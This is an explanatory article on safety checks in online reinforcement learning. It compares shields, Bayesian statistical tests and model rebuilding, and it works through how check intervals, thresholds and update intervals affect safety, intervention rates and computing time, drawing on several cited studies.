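# How often and how strictly to run safety checks in online reinforcement learning

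## What is a safety check in online reinforcement learning, and which settings govern it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery drone, which cell of a map it occupies), picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The next state depends partly on chance, since wind may carry the drone one cell further east than it steered. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the reward for each move, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

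A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent learns over many episodes, each running from a starting state to an end such as a delivery, a crash or a step limit. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return. An episode's return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is one common way to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect from action a in state s. After each move, it shifts that estimate slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the state it reached.

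An agent that only repeated its best known action would never find a better one, so it also has to explore. It usually does this by picking a random action with a small probability ε and the best known action otherwise. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) set ε to 0.05 in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so one move in twenty was random.

In online reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own actions as it takes them. Its random moves are harmless in a simulator but can do real damage on a street or a factory floor. Researchers mostly run their experiments in simulators, but they count each failure during learning as if it had happened to a real machine. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting reward for unsafe behaviour doesn't guarantee safety, even once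 the agent has stopped exploring. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents in five environments with only such a penalty as protection. In two of them, risky routes earned so much reward that the finished policies broke the safety requirement in 40.1% and 99.2% of episodes.

A safety check is any procedure that runs during learning and decides whether an action, or recent behaviour as a whole, is acceptably safe, which the penalty does not do.

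### What the check enforces

The designer first marks some states as unsafe, and a violation occurs when the agent enters one. The strictest requirement is that this never happens. Real machines often can't guarantee that. A drone, for example, can't rule out another aircraft flying into it. The designer then requires instead that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most λ, a risk bound that covers a whole episode from its first step. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses this form of requirement.

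Because the bound covers the whole episode, small risks add up. Four moves that each carry a 3% chance of disaster give an episode risk of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. An agent with λ = 10% could make three such moves but not a fourth.

### Shields, statistical tests and rebuilt models

A **shield** checks each action the agent proposes against the current state, lets safe actions through, and replaces unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They described placing the shield either before the agent, where it provides a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it corrects the agent's choice. In both positions, the shield has to look more than one step ahead and reject any action that leads to a state from which harm is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake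 long before the edge, so the shield has to reject actions that would leave it too little room to stop.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the shield's check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the designer's method can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The shield can replace an unverified action with a random verified action, the verified action closest to the one proposed, or the output of a backup policy, which is a cautious controller that can take over. The verified actions are only a subset of the safe ones, so some of the shield's interventions are false alarms that block actions that would have done no harm.

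**Statistical tests.** These checks use the outcomes of whole episodes as evidence. After each online episode, Ji and Filieri update a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the violation probability is. If the curve starts flat, k violations in n episodes turn it into Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2); ten falls in 50 episodes put the mean at about 0.21. They then compute the odds that the true probability is above λ. If the odds exceed a preset number β, learning in the real environment stops, and the agent practises in small simulations built from its own record of failures before it goes back online with a fresh test. To limit false alarms, the test cannot trigger until it has 50 samples.

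This test never blocks an action, and it uses violations as part of its evidence, so some harm occurs before it provides any protection. The detection delay is the time between behaviour becoming too risky and the check acting.

**Rebuilding the model** is a check in a slightly loose sense, but it determines which actions count as safe. A shield's quality depends on how well it estimates the probability of each action's outcomes, and in most applications nobody knows those probabilities beforehand. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely each outcome is. Their program counts every transition it observes. Every u episodes (1,000 by default), it uses the counts to calculate a range for each probability and computes a new shield from those ranges, by default assuming the worst value in each.

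A rebuild changes which actions the shield permits for the next 1,000 episodes, sometimes drastically, but does not itself stop anything. Before the first rebuild there are no data, so the worst case looks very unsafe almost everywhere and hardly any action qualifies. The shield then permits only actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the safest available. In three of the five environments, the reward dropped temporarily after a rebuild because the agent had to adapt to the new set of permitted actions.

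### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The check interval is the time, or the number of steps or episodes, between two runs of the same check. The threshold is the level of estimated risk, or of evidence, at which the check acts. The update interval is the number of steps or episodes between rebuilds of the model that the check uses. A designer chooses all three. The intervention rate is how often the check blocks, replaces or interrupts the agent's actions. It depends on those three choices and on what the agent tries to do, so the designer can't set it directly.

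A small example shows how these settings differ. A robot crosses an icy grid with a pit along one side. Each move has a 3% chance of a slip, which has no effect unless the robot is beside the pit, where it falls in. The risk bound λ is 10% per episode. Training lasts 100 moves over five episodes, and the robot proposes 20 moves along the edge, four in each episode. If a move's estimated chance of a fall exceeds the shield's threshold, the shield blocks the move and steers the robot away from the pit. We assume, unrealistically, that blocking a move does not change what the robot proposes next.

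| Setting | Runs of the shield | Moves blocked | Edge moves carried out | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, threshold 2% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Every second move, threshold 2% | 50 | 10 | 10 | about 0.3 |
| Every move, threshold 5% | 100 | 0 | 20 | about 0.6 |
| Every move, threshold 5%, model still at a first estimate of 6% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Every move, threshold 2%, robot now proposes only 5 edge moves | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

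Doubling the check interval halves the computing work but leaves half of the edge moves unchecked. Raising the threshold to 5% leaves the computing work unchanged, but the shield never intervenes. Knowing that this shield checks every move is therefore not enough to tell how tightly it controls the robot, or whether it controls it at all.

With the threshold at 5%, the robot also breaks its requirement. Each edge move passes the shield, but four of them together carry the 11.5% risk computed earlier, which exceeds the λ of 10%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee the bound on the whole episode. The two limits are easy to confuse because papers use "threshold" for both. Heck and colleagues call the episode bound the "safety threshold", while Brorholt and colleagues use "threshold"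 for the number their shield applies to each action over the next 100 steps (0.05 by default). Ji and Filieri's test uses both limits, with λ as the risk bound and β as the threshold.

The update interval explains the row with the outdated model. Suppose the robot starts with a cautious guess that 6% of moves slip, and that 100 moves on ordinary ice, where slipping is harmless, are enough to lower the estimate to 3%. If the designer rebuilds the model after those 100 moves, there are only the 20 blocks shown in the table. If the designer waits for 1,000 moves, there are 200, all caused by the outdated estimate. More frequent updates make the agent less cautious here, but they would make it more cautious if the first guess had been too low.

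In the last row, the designer has changed nothing, but the intervention rate falls from 20 to 5 per hundred moves because the robot has learned to keep away from the pit.

A safety check meant to run on every move may still skip some. In Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm, one move in twenty is exploratory, chosen at random from the full list of actions, and bypasses the shield. This is deliberate, because an agent limited to permitted actions may never collect the data that would show other actions to be safe.

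### Measuring safety while the agent learns

Most experiments report violations, return, the share of actions blocked and computing time, and each can mislead if read alone.

Brorholt and colleagues record a running count of unsafe episodes while the agent learns and the probability that its final policy produces an unsafe one. These measures can differ, because a method can produce a safe final policy after many unsafe episodes in training. Return shows how much performance was given up for safety, which matters because an agent that never moves also has no violations. Computing time is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the time per run, so it depends directly on the check interval and the update interval and only loosely on the threshold.

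The share of blocked actions is the hardest of these to interpret because it can be low for different reasons. In the table, it is low in one case because the threshold is too loose to catch unsafe actions, and in another because the robot has learned to act safely. Only the count of falls distinguishes these cases.

When an agent can enter a forbidden zone and carry on, experimenters assign a cost, typically 1, to each step inside the zone and divide the total by the number of training steps to get the cost rate. This rate can be the same for one long lapse as for many brief ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates this with two paths around a forbidden circle that have similar total cost. The agent spends eight consecutive steps inside the circle on one path, while on the other it repeatedly touches the boundary but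 never stays for more than three steps.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), reflects this difference. They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, d, by the episode's length, l. They keep the largest d/l from each batch of episodes that the agent collects between policy updates, then average these maxima over a stretch of training, usually a third of it. In 50-step episodes, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. A variant averages only the worst batches.

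Algorithms with the same cost rate can have very different EMCC scores. On the hardest level of the test environment, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 on EMCC and WCSAC scored 0.50. These are averages of only three runs, but if anything the comparison is unfair to CPO, because it collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value.

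EMCC can also make an agent look safer than it is. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, scored 0.19 in the same period because it had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden circle, at a cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore consider EMCC together with total cost.

EMCC is especially relevant to the check interval. If a shield runs only every tenth step, an agent that strays just after one check can stay in the zone for nine steps before the next, and a total would not show whether those steps were consecutive. EMCC would add little in the icy grid, where a fall ends the episode and so no lapse lasts longer than one step.

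## What happened when one experiment varied both the check interval and the threshold?

In 2023, Ji and Filieri tried nine combinations of check interval and threshold, giving an early account of how these settings trade safety against computing time and caution. Their check is the statistical test from the previous section. Each intervention sends the agent to offline training in simulations, which takes computing time and changes how the agent behaves afterwards.

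### From a failed test to offline training

The agent starts with no knowledge of the dangers and discovers an unsafe state only by entering it, which ends the episode. The program then repeats this cycle until the policy settles:

1. It starts a fresh test with risk bound λ and threshold β, and the agent learns online. In grids the agent uses Q-learning. In continuous spaces it uses DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table.
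2. Once the test has its minimum of 50 samples and its odds exceed β, online learning stops.
3. The program adds the new episodes to its record and updates a simplified map of the environment, which groups states into boxes. Every state known to be unsafe must lie in an unsafe box. A limited share of safe states may end up there too (5% in three environments, 15% in the fourth).
4. From this map, it extracts several counterexamples. A counterexample is a smallest part of the map in which the probability of a violation already exceeds λ.
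5. The agent trains in a simulation of each counterexample and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. It then goes back online, and the cycle restarts.

In the icy grid from the previous section, three edge moves stay within the risk bound and four exceed it, so the smallest counterexample is a route with four edge moves. In a larger map, finding a counterexample is an optimisation problem. The solver looks for the fewest transitions that break the bound and favours actions with high Q-values, because the agent is most likely to choose those. To get a different counterexample, the program rules out some of the actions it selected before and solves the problem again.

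The simulation starts where real episodes start and follows the actions in the counterexample. It draws each next box at random, according to the frequencies in the agent's record, and looks up a real transition from the current box to that one. If the record contains none, the simulation discards the run. When a run ends in an unsafe state, the penalty lowers the Q-value of the last action, and the usual Q-learning update also lowers the Q-values of the actions that led up to it.

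Offline training makes the agent less likely to choose the penalised actions, but the agent can still take them when it explores. Ji and Filieri argue that learning therefore still converges to a policy with the highest possible reward, if at least one such policy meets the safety requirement. If none does, the Q-values can oscillate because online learning raises the values of the most rewarding actions and offline training lowers them. The designer then has to relax the requirement or choose between reward and safety.

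The program resets the test after each offline phase because the agent is likely to behave differently afterwards. Suppose 30 of the first 50 episodes end in a violation, offline training then lowers the true rate to 10%, and λ is 20%. If the test kept the old episodes, the average violation rate would stay above 20% for about another 200 episodes, and the program could keep sending a safe agent back to offline training.

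The reset delays the next intervention, because the new test also needs 50 samples before it can trigger one. If the training didn't help and six episodes in ten still end in a violation, about 30 more violations occur before that intervention, even with a check after every episode.

### The test worked by hand

If λ = 0.2 and the Beta distribution starts flat, it becomes Beta(k + 1, 51 − k) after k violations in 50 episodes. The probability that the true violation rate is above 0.2 is the area under this curve to the right of 0.2. That area equals the probability of at most k successes in 51 independent trials with a success chance of 0.2, so a binomial calculator can compute it. Dividing this area by the area to the left of 0.2 gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after seeing the data.

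| Violations in 50 episodes | Probability that the true rate is above 0.2 | Posterior odds | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.2% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 41.6% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 55.6% | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 79.3% | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 87.4% | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 92.9% | 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 98.2% | 55 | 14 |

Raising the threshold on the posterior odds from 1 to 10 increases the number of violations needed to trigger offline training from 10 to 14.

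Those four violations make a large difference to the test's error rates. In a single check after 50 episodes, a threshold of 1 raises an alarm at 10 violations and a threshold of 10 raises one at 14. An agent with a true violation rate of 15% meets the requirement, but it triggers a false alarm about 21% of the time at the lower threshold and about 1.3% of the time at the higher one. An agent with a true rate of 30% breaks the requirement, and the check detects this 96% of the time at the lower threshold but only 67% of the time at the higher one. The higher threshold therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection. Repeating the check after every further episode creates more chances for a false alarm, unless the test stays valid under repeated inspection.

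The threshold matters less as the test collects more episodes. After 50 episodes, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 raises the required share of violations from about 20% to 28%. After 500 episodes, the same change raises it only from about 20% (100 violations) to 22.4% (112 violations). A long check interval can therefore weaken the effect of the threshold, because each decision rests on more data.

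The last column of the table differs from the posterior odds because it corrects for the odds set by the flat curve before the first episode. A flat curve spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1, so 80% of it lies above 0.2, and the prior odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of the agent being too risky. A Bayes factor divides the posterior odds by these prior odds to measure how far the data alone have moved the odds. Ten violations in 50 episodes give a Bayes factor of 0.31, so they are evidence that the agent is safe enough, even though the posterior odds still favour it being too risky.

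Ji and Filieri call β a Bayes factor, but their description of the test compares β with the odds of a violation rate above λ. The formula in their appendix, P(H₀|S)/P(H₁|S), is also a ratio of posterior probabilities, where S is the data and H₀ and H₁ are the two hypotheses. Anyone who reimplements the method has to first decide which quantity to compare with β. At β = 1, triggering offline training takes 10 violations in 50 episodes if β applies to the posterior odds, and 13 if it applies to a true Bayes factor.

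The prior odds also show why the test needs a minimum of 50 samples. Without this minimum, a threshold of 1 on the posterior odds would trigger the test after the agent's first two episodes even if both were safe, since the odds would still be 1.05.

### Results in four environments

All four environments are navigation tasks in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In DiscreteGrid, the agent must reach two goals in a fixed order, and each move has a 15% chance of going in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout, but positions are continuous and the length of each move varies. FrozenLake8x8 is a lake of 64 cells with holes in the ice, where only one move in three goes in the intended direction and the rest go sideways. In MarsRover, a simulated rover looks for a target on a map of Melas Chasma, a canyon on Mars. The map has unsafe regions that boxes can't outline exactly.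 Ji and Filieri set λ to 0.35 for FrozenLake8x8 and 0.2 for the other three, based on how unpredictable each environment is.

They compared their method with ordinary Q-learning in the two grid worlds with discrete states and with DQN in the two continuous ones. In the discrete worlds, they also compared it with QL-LCRL, which adjusts the reward during learning to encourage behaviour that fits a formal description of the task. Each cell below gives the safety rate during exploration, followed by the reward. The target safety rate is 1 − λ.

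| Environment | Target safety rate | Q-learning or DQN | QL-LCRL | With counterexample training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 / 0.924 | 0.387 / 0.99 | 0.572 / 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 / 0.55 | 0.401 / 0.54 | 0.443 / 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 / 0.753 | not applicable | 0.687 / 0.78 |
| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 / 0.947 | not applicable | 0.775 / 0.86 |

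Counterexample training had the highest safety rate in every environment. It earned less reward only in MarsRover, where DQN earned about 10% more. None of the safety rates in the table reaches its target, but they include the early episodes, when the agent knew nothing about the dangers. Ji and Filieri report that the agent met the target later in training, and that it did so sooner in DiscreteGrid than on the lake.

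The abstract of the conference version, *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that safety violations fell by an average of 40.3% compared with Q-learning and DQN. The results in the table match this figure only as a relative increase in the safety rate, which is how the paper's introduction describes it. In DiscreteGrid, for example, the safety rate rose by 91%, from 0.299 to 0.572, while the share of unsafe episodes fell by 39%, from 0.701 to 0.428. Averaged over the four environments, the share of unsafe episodes fell by about 29%. The corresponding reduction against QL-LCRL is about 19%, while the abstract gives 29.1%.

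The intervention rate changed during training even though the settings stayed the same. In DiscreteGrid, the test triggered no offline phases after the first 1,000 episodes. In HybridGrid and MarsRover, offline phases became less frequent over time. Offline phases were most frequent on the lake, where the slippery ice makes it hard to learn a stable policy.

During an offline phase on a MacBook Air, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per problem in DiscreteGrid, 0.71 on the lake, 2.31 in HybridGrid and 3.87 in MarsRover. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in all but DiscreteGrid. Each offline phase used an average of 6, 11, 19 and 21 counterexamples in the same four environments. If the laptop solves one problem per counterexample, in sequence, an offline phase takes about half a second of solver time in DiscreteGrid and about 80 seconds in MarsRover,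 plus simulation time.

Running the test only requires updating two counts and calculating an area under a curve, so the method's extra computing time depends almost entirely on how often the test triggers offline training, rather than on how often the test runs.

### Does frequent triggering make the agent too cautious?

In their appendix, Ji and Filieri argue that triggering offline training more often makes exploration safer but takes more computing time. They add that it can make learning too conservative, because the extra training also penalises behaviour with a reasonable level of risk. They warn that with a very low threshold, the agent may explore only safe regions and fail at its task.

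These claims are about the intervention rate. The threshold affects that rate directly, while the check interval only determines when the test gets an opportunity to act. To see how sensitive the method is to both, Ji and Filieri combined thresholds of 1, 2 and 10 with intervals of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 on the frozen lake. These are the results for five of the nine combinations:

| Threshold (β) | Check interval | Safety rate | Reward |
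|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 39.6% | 0.708 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.71% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 36.8% | 0.521 |
| 2 | 500 | 40.73% | 0.554 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 42.02% | 0.655 |

With the threshold at 10, the shortest interval gave both the highest safety rate and the highest reward. The reward rose from 0.521 to 0.708 as the interval got shorter, whereas it should have fallen if more frequent checks had made the agent too cautious.

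A likely reason is that safety and reward largely go together on the lake. Falling into a hole ends the episode, so an agent that learns earlier to avoid holes also reaches the goal more often. The combination with the fewest chances to intervene and the higher evidence requirement (interval 2,000, threshold 10) also came closest to ordinary Q-learning, which had a safety rate of 33.9% and a reward of 0.55 in the main experiment.

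Lowering the threshold improved safety in both comparisons but had mixed effects on reward. At an interval of 2,000, lowering it from 10 to 1 raised the safety rate by 5.2 percentage points and the reward by 0.134. At an interval of 500, lowering it from 10 to 2 raised the safety rate by only 1.1 points and reduced the reward by 0.154. Over-conservative learning could explain the drop in reward at 500, but not the increase at 2,000.

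Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ji and Filieri give no measure of spread for these results, and three unrelated numbers fall in descending order one time in six. They also ran tests on the same lake with different penalty sizes and numbers of simulated episodes per counterexample, which give a rough idea of the noise. The safety rate in those runs ranged from 40.4% to 45.8%, without a clear pattern. Heavier penalties steadily lowered it with 50 simulated episodes per counterexample and steadily raised it with 100.

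If that variation is mostly noise, the 2.8-point difference in safety rate between the shortest and longest intervals means little. The 0.187 difference in reward is more convincing because it is larger than the range of rewards in the penalty runs (0.121). Ji and Filieri present both sets of runs as evidence that their method is robust to its settings.

The threshold should matter little on the lake for much of the training. With λ = 0.35 and a flat starting curve, a threshold of 1 on the posterior odds requires 18 violations in 50 episodes, and a threshold of 10 requires 22. Ordinary Q-learning had a violation rate of about 66% on the lake, or about 33 violations in 50 episodes, which is enough to trigger offline training at either threshold. The choice between 1 and 10 makes a difference only once the agent's violation rate has fallen close to 35%.

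The warning about very low thresholds remains untested because the lowest threshold in these runs was 1. A threshold of 0.1 would test it. In the worked example with λ = 0.2, that threshold would send the agent to offline training after only 6 violations in 50 episodes, a rate of 12%.

The effect of the interval is harder to interpret partly because Ji and Filieri don't state whether 500 means steps or episodes. If it means episodes, the test reaches its 50-sample minimum long before each check, and an agent that becomes unsafe just after one check can continue for hundreds of episodes before the next. If it means steps, several checks may pass before the test has 50 samples, and the minimum could then delay detection more than the interval does.

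The number of offline phases at each setting is also missing. A shorter interval gives the test more opportunities to trigger offline training, but it may lead to fewer offline phases overall if the early ones teach the agent to avoid the holes. We can't tell from the safety rates and rewards whether shorter intervals led to more offline phases or fewer.

These results from one environment cast doubt on a general rule that more frequent checks reduce reward, but they don't establish the opposite rule. They also don't show that 500 is the best interval even on this lake, since it was the shortest one tested. MarsRover would be a better test for excessive caution, because it is the only one of the four environments where counterexample training raised the safety rate but lowered the reward. Ji and Filieri did not vary the interval and the threshold there.

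## What does a safety check cost in computing time?

A safety check uses computing time when it runs and again when it intervenes. The average cost per learning step is

cost per step = (cost of one check ÷ check interval) + (intervention rate × cost of one intervention)

with the interval in steps and the intervention rate in interventions per step. Suppose a check takes 4 milliseconds (ms), runs every tenth step and intervenes once in 50 steps, and each intervention takes 5 ms. Running the check adds 0.4 ms to the average step, and the interventions add 0.1 ms.

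Interventions take much more computing time in some methods than in others. When a shield rejects an action, the program only has to pick another one. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) ends the episode, so the agent has to start again. Ji and Filieri's test sends the agent to offline training, which takes about 80 seconds of solver time in MarsRover.

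Interventions make up most of the total when one intervention takes longer than all the checks that run between two interventions. If Ji and Filieri's test takes 0.01 ms and runs 1,000 times for each offline phase it triggers, the tests take 10 ms in total, compared with 80,000 ms for the offline phase.

Running a shield's check usually takes more computing time than intervening does. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports the intervention rate and runtime for the Point robot on four tasks. Episodes took between 5% and 45% longer than with the baseline method. The 45% increase came on a task where the shield intervened only 7.5% of the time, while the task with the highest intervention rate, 29%, had a 35% increase. The runtimes include a second safety mechanism that worked alongside the shield, but they clearly did not rise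 with the intervention rate.

The formula leaves out occasional work. Per step, a computation done once before training adds its running time divided by the total number of steps, and rebuilding the model adds its running time divided by the update interval.

### Computing the risks once, before training

If the designer has a model of the environment, a program can work out in advance how risky every action is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library for this, with the following workflow:

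1. The designer supplies a formal model of the environment that covers only the features relevant to safety. For the grid worlds that come with the library, the software writes this model automatically.
2. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state and stores the results. The risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest possible policy.
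3. During training, the software looks up the current state before each move and gives the agent a list of the actions whose risk is within the threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones.

The computationally intensive second step does not use the threshold, so the designer can change the threshold without recalculating the risks. A stricter threshold blocks more actions but takes no more computing time.

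Pranger and Könighofer tested shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent slipped sideways with a probability of 0.1. They averaged five training runs for each setting. With either threshold, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another grid, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the shield used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded agent did not learn to avoid the opponent.

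They report no computing times, but they note that the software has to list every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces. For a larger problem, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier shield that looked ten steps ahead in a setting with several moving agents. Computing that shield in advance took about six hours on a standard laptop, or about 22 ms per step if spread over a million training steps.

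The program also has to repeat the calculation whenever the model changes. Brorholt and colleagues rebuild their model every 1,000 episodes, and a six-hour calculation may be acceptable once but not that often.

A table with one risk per state and action also omits the risks the agent took earlier in the episode. Heck and colleagues show that these can determine whether an action is acceptable, so they build shields from recorded histories instead, either before the agent starts or while it operates. These shields are safe from the start and permit more actions as the record grows, but they can need a very large record to become permissive.

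### Computing the risks at each decision

The alternative is to calculate risks only for the states the agent is about to reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tried this in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake can change direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each option at the next crossing.

They timed 200 of these calculations for each lookahead, which is the number of future steps the calculation covers. Up to a lookahead of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the lookahead, whereas lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 made little difference. A lookahead of 15 steps was enough to prevent all losses from collisions while a simple Q-learning agent trained.

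At one second per decision, six hours is enough for 21,600 decisions, so precomputation would save time only if the agent made more decisions than that with the same model. The comparison is rough because the two shields had different environments and lookaheads.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compare several kinds of check within one method. Their agent has a task policy that seeks reward and a backup policy trained to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the check estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate exceeds the risk allowed for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead. The method's three modes differ in how they estimate this probability.

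With a known model, the program calculates the safe actions before training and looks them up at each step. With an estimated model, it counts the transitions it observes and recalculates the risk from their frequencies at every decision. With no model, it learns a table of risks directly from experience, much as Q-learning learns returns, and compares one entry with the risk allowance.

Goodall and Belardinelli measured speed in frames per second, where a frame is one complete learning step. The table converts their figures to milliseconds per step, with frames per second in brackets. The states counted include the information the program has to store to apply the safety rule, such as how many steps remain to reach a safe zone.

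| Environment | States | Lookahead | Known model or no model | Estimated model, exact calculation | Estimated model, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 40 | 5 | 0.4 (2,600) | 0.8 (1,300) | 11 (90) |
| Bridge crossing | 800 | 4 | 0.5 (2,200) | 1.0 (1,000) | 13 (80) |
| 15 × 15 grid | 4,950 | 12 | 0.5 (2,000) | 1.9 (525) | 17 (60) |
| Mini Pacman | 16,248 | 20 | 0.4 (2,600) | 4.0 (250) | 37 (27) |

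Ordinary Q-learning without a check runs about as fast as the known-model mode, so nearly all the extra time in the last two columns comes from the check. In Mini Pacman, the check takes about 3.6 ms with the exact calculation and 36.7 ms with sampling.

Sampling is slowest because the program simulates 10,000 possible futures to judge a single action, which can take 200,000 simulated moves with a lookahead of 20 steps. The exact calculation needs only about 20 matrix multiplications, one for each step, and each covers all states at once.

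These multiplications take longer as the model grows. The exact check took about nine times as long in Mini Pacman as in media streaming, and the sampled check about three and a half times as long. Sampling might be faster than the exact check in a much larger model. The lookahead also rose from 5 to 20 steps between these two environments, so the figures don't isolate the effect of model size.

The sampled check can also be less reliable than its computing time suggests. The formula in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof requires about 80 million samples per check at the precision and confidence they chose for these environments, but they used 8,124 in the learning experiments. The formula greatly overestimates the number of samples needed for rare events, but the proven guarantee still does not cover a check with so few.

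The fast checks differ greatly in accuracy. In Mini Pacman, the agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting food, and the safety limit is being caught by the ghost in at most 1% of episodes. Over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, the known-model agent was caught in 0.3% of episodes and had an average return of 0.995. The check without a model was just as fast, but the agent was caught in 10.6% of episodes. The estimated-model agent was caught in 1.6% of episodes, close to the limit, but its average return was only 0.063.

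### Checking every tenth step

The totals below apply the cost model to the Mini Pacman figures to show how much time a longer interval between checks would save. They include the 0.4 ms that a learning step takes without an expensive check. Interventions add little time here, because each one requires only another action and a table update.

| Type of check | Every step | Every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
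| Precomputed or learned table | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Estimated model, exact calculation | 4.0 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Estimated model, 10,000 samples | 37 ms | 4.1 ms |

Over a million steps, the longer interval would cut the time for the sampled version from about ten hours to just over one. The exact calculation takes about that long when it runs at every step. With a table, skipping checks saves almost no time.

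Skipping checks also removes the safety guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of a violation stays within λ for the whole episode if the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the risk allowances for all steps add up to no more than λ, and every action from the task policy passes a correct check. Mini Pacman has a λ of 1% and episodes of up to 100 steps, so an even split allows 0.01% per step. If the check runs every tenth step, 90 of the 100 actions have no such limit. A single unchecked action with a 1% risk would use up the episode's entire allowance.

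The designer could keep the guarantee by letting the backup policy act on the nine steps between checks. The check already assumes that the backup policy takes over after the proposed action, so those nine steps need no separate allowance. However, the task policy would then control only one step in ten, so the agent might make little progress.

How much a check slows training also depends on how long the rest of each step takes. Goodall and Belardinelli combined their method with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a neural network to simulate the environment. The check used 512 simulated futures, each 30 or 50 steps long, but training took only about twice as long as without the check. In Mini Pacman, the sampled check made each step almost 100 times slower, because an ordinary Q-learning step takes so little time.

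### When the check misses its deadline

In a simulator, a slow check only prolongs training, because the simulation pauses until the check finishes. A physical system keeps moving while the check runs. If a robot needs a command every 10 ms and the check takes 37 ms, the robot has to act before the result arrives, so the check can't block that action.

Running the check less often does not solve this problem. When the sampled check runs every tenth step, it takes an average of 3.7 ms per step, but each run still takes 37 ms. The deadline applies to the slowest run, whereas the cost model and the frames per second describe averages.

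Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no upper limit on computing time. They restrict it to settings where the agent can wait or do something else until the calculation finishes. For example, a service robot can stop at the end of a corridor. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it would need a backup policy that acts immediately and keeps it safe until the result arrives.

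If the model is small and stable enough, precomputation avoids most of the delay by reducing the check to a table lookup. Otherwise, the program can start calculating before the agent's next decision. In Snake, the program starts as soon as the snake leaves a crossing and considers every move the opponent might make in the meantime. Each option has its own calculation, so several processors can share the work. If the opponent commits to a direction early, the program can update the risks and reuse much of its earlier work. Starting early is far less useful when the agent has to decide at every step, because there is almost no time between decisions and the number of possible futures becomes very large.

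An approximate check can also meet a tighter deadline by using fewer samples, a shorter lookahead or a learned table of risks. Fewer samples make the estimate less precise, and a shorter lookahead can let the agent enter a state where every available action is dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues therefore recommend a lookahead longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points. A learned table is the fastest option, but it is unreliable until the agent has enough experience. In Mini Pacman, for example, 10.6% of episodes were unsafe.

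## How does the time between two action checks change what must be blocked?

An action that a shield permits continues until the next check, so it must be safe for that whole time and leave the agent room to stop afterwards. A longer interval therefore forces the shield to intervene earlier.

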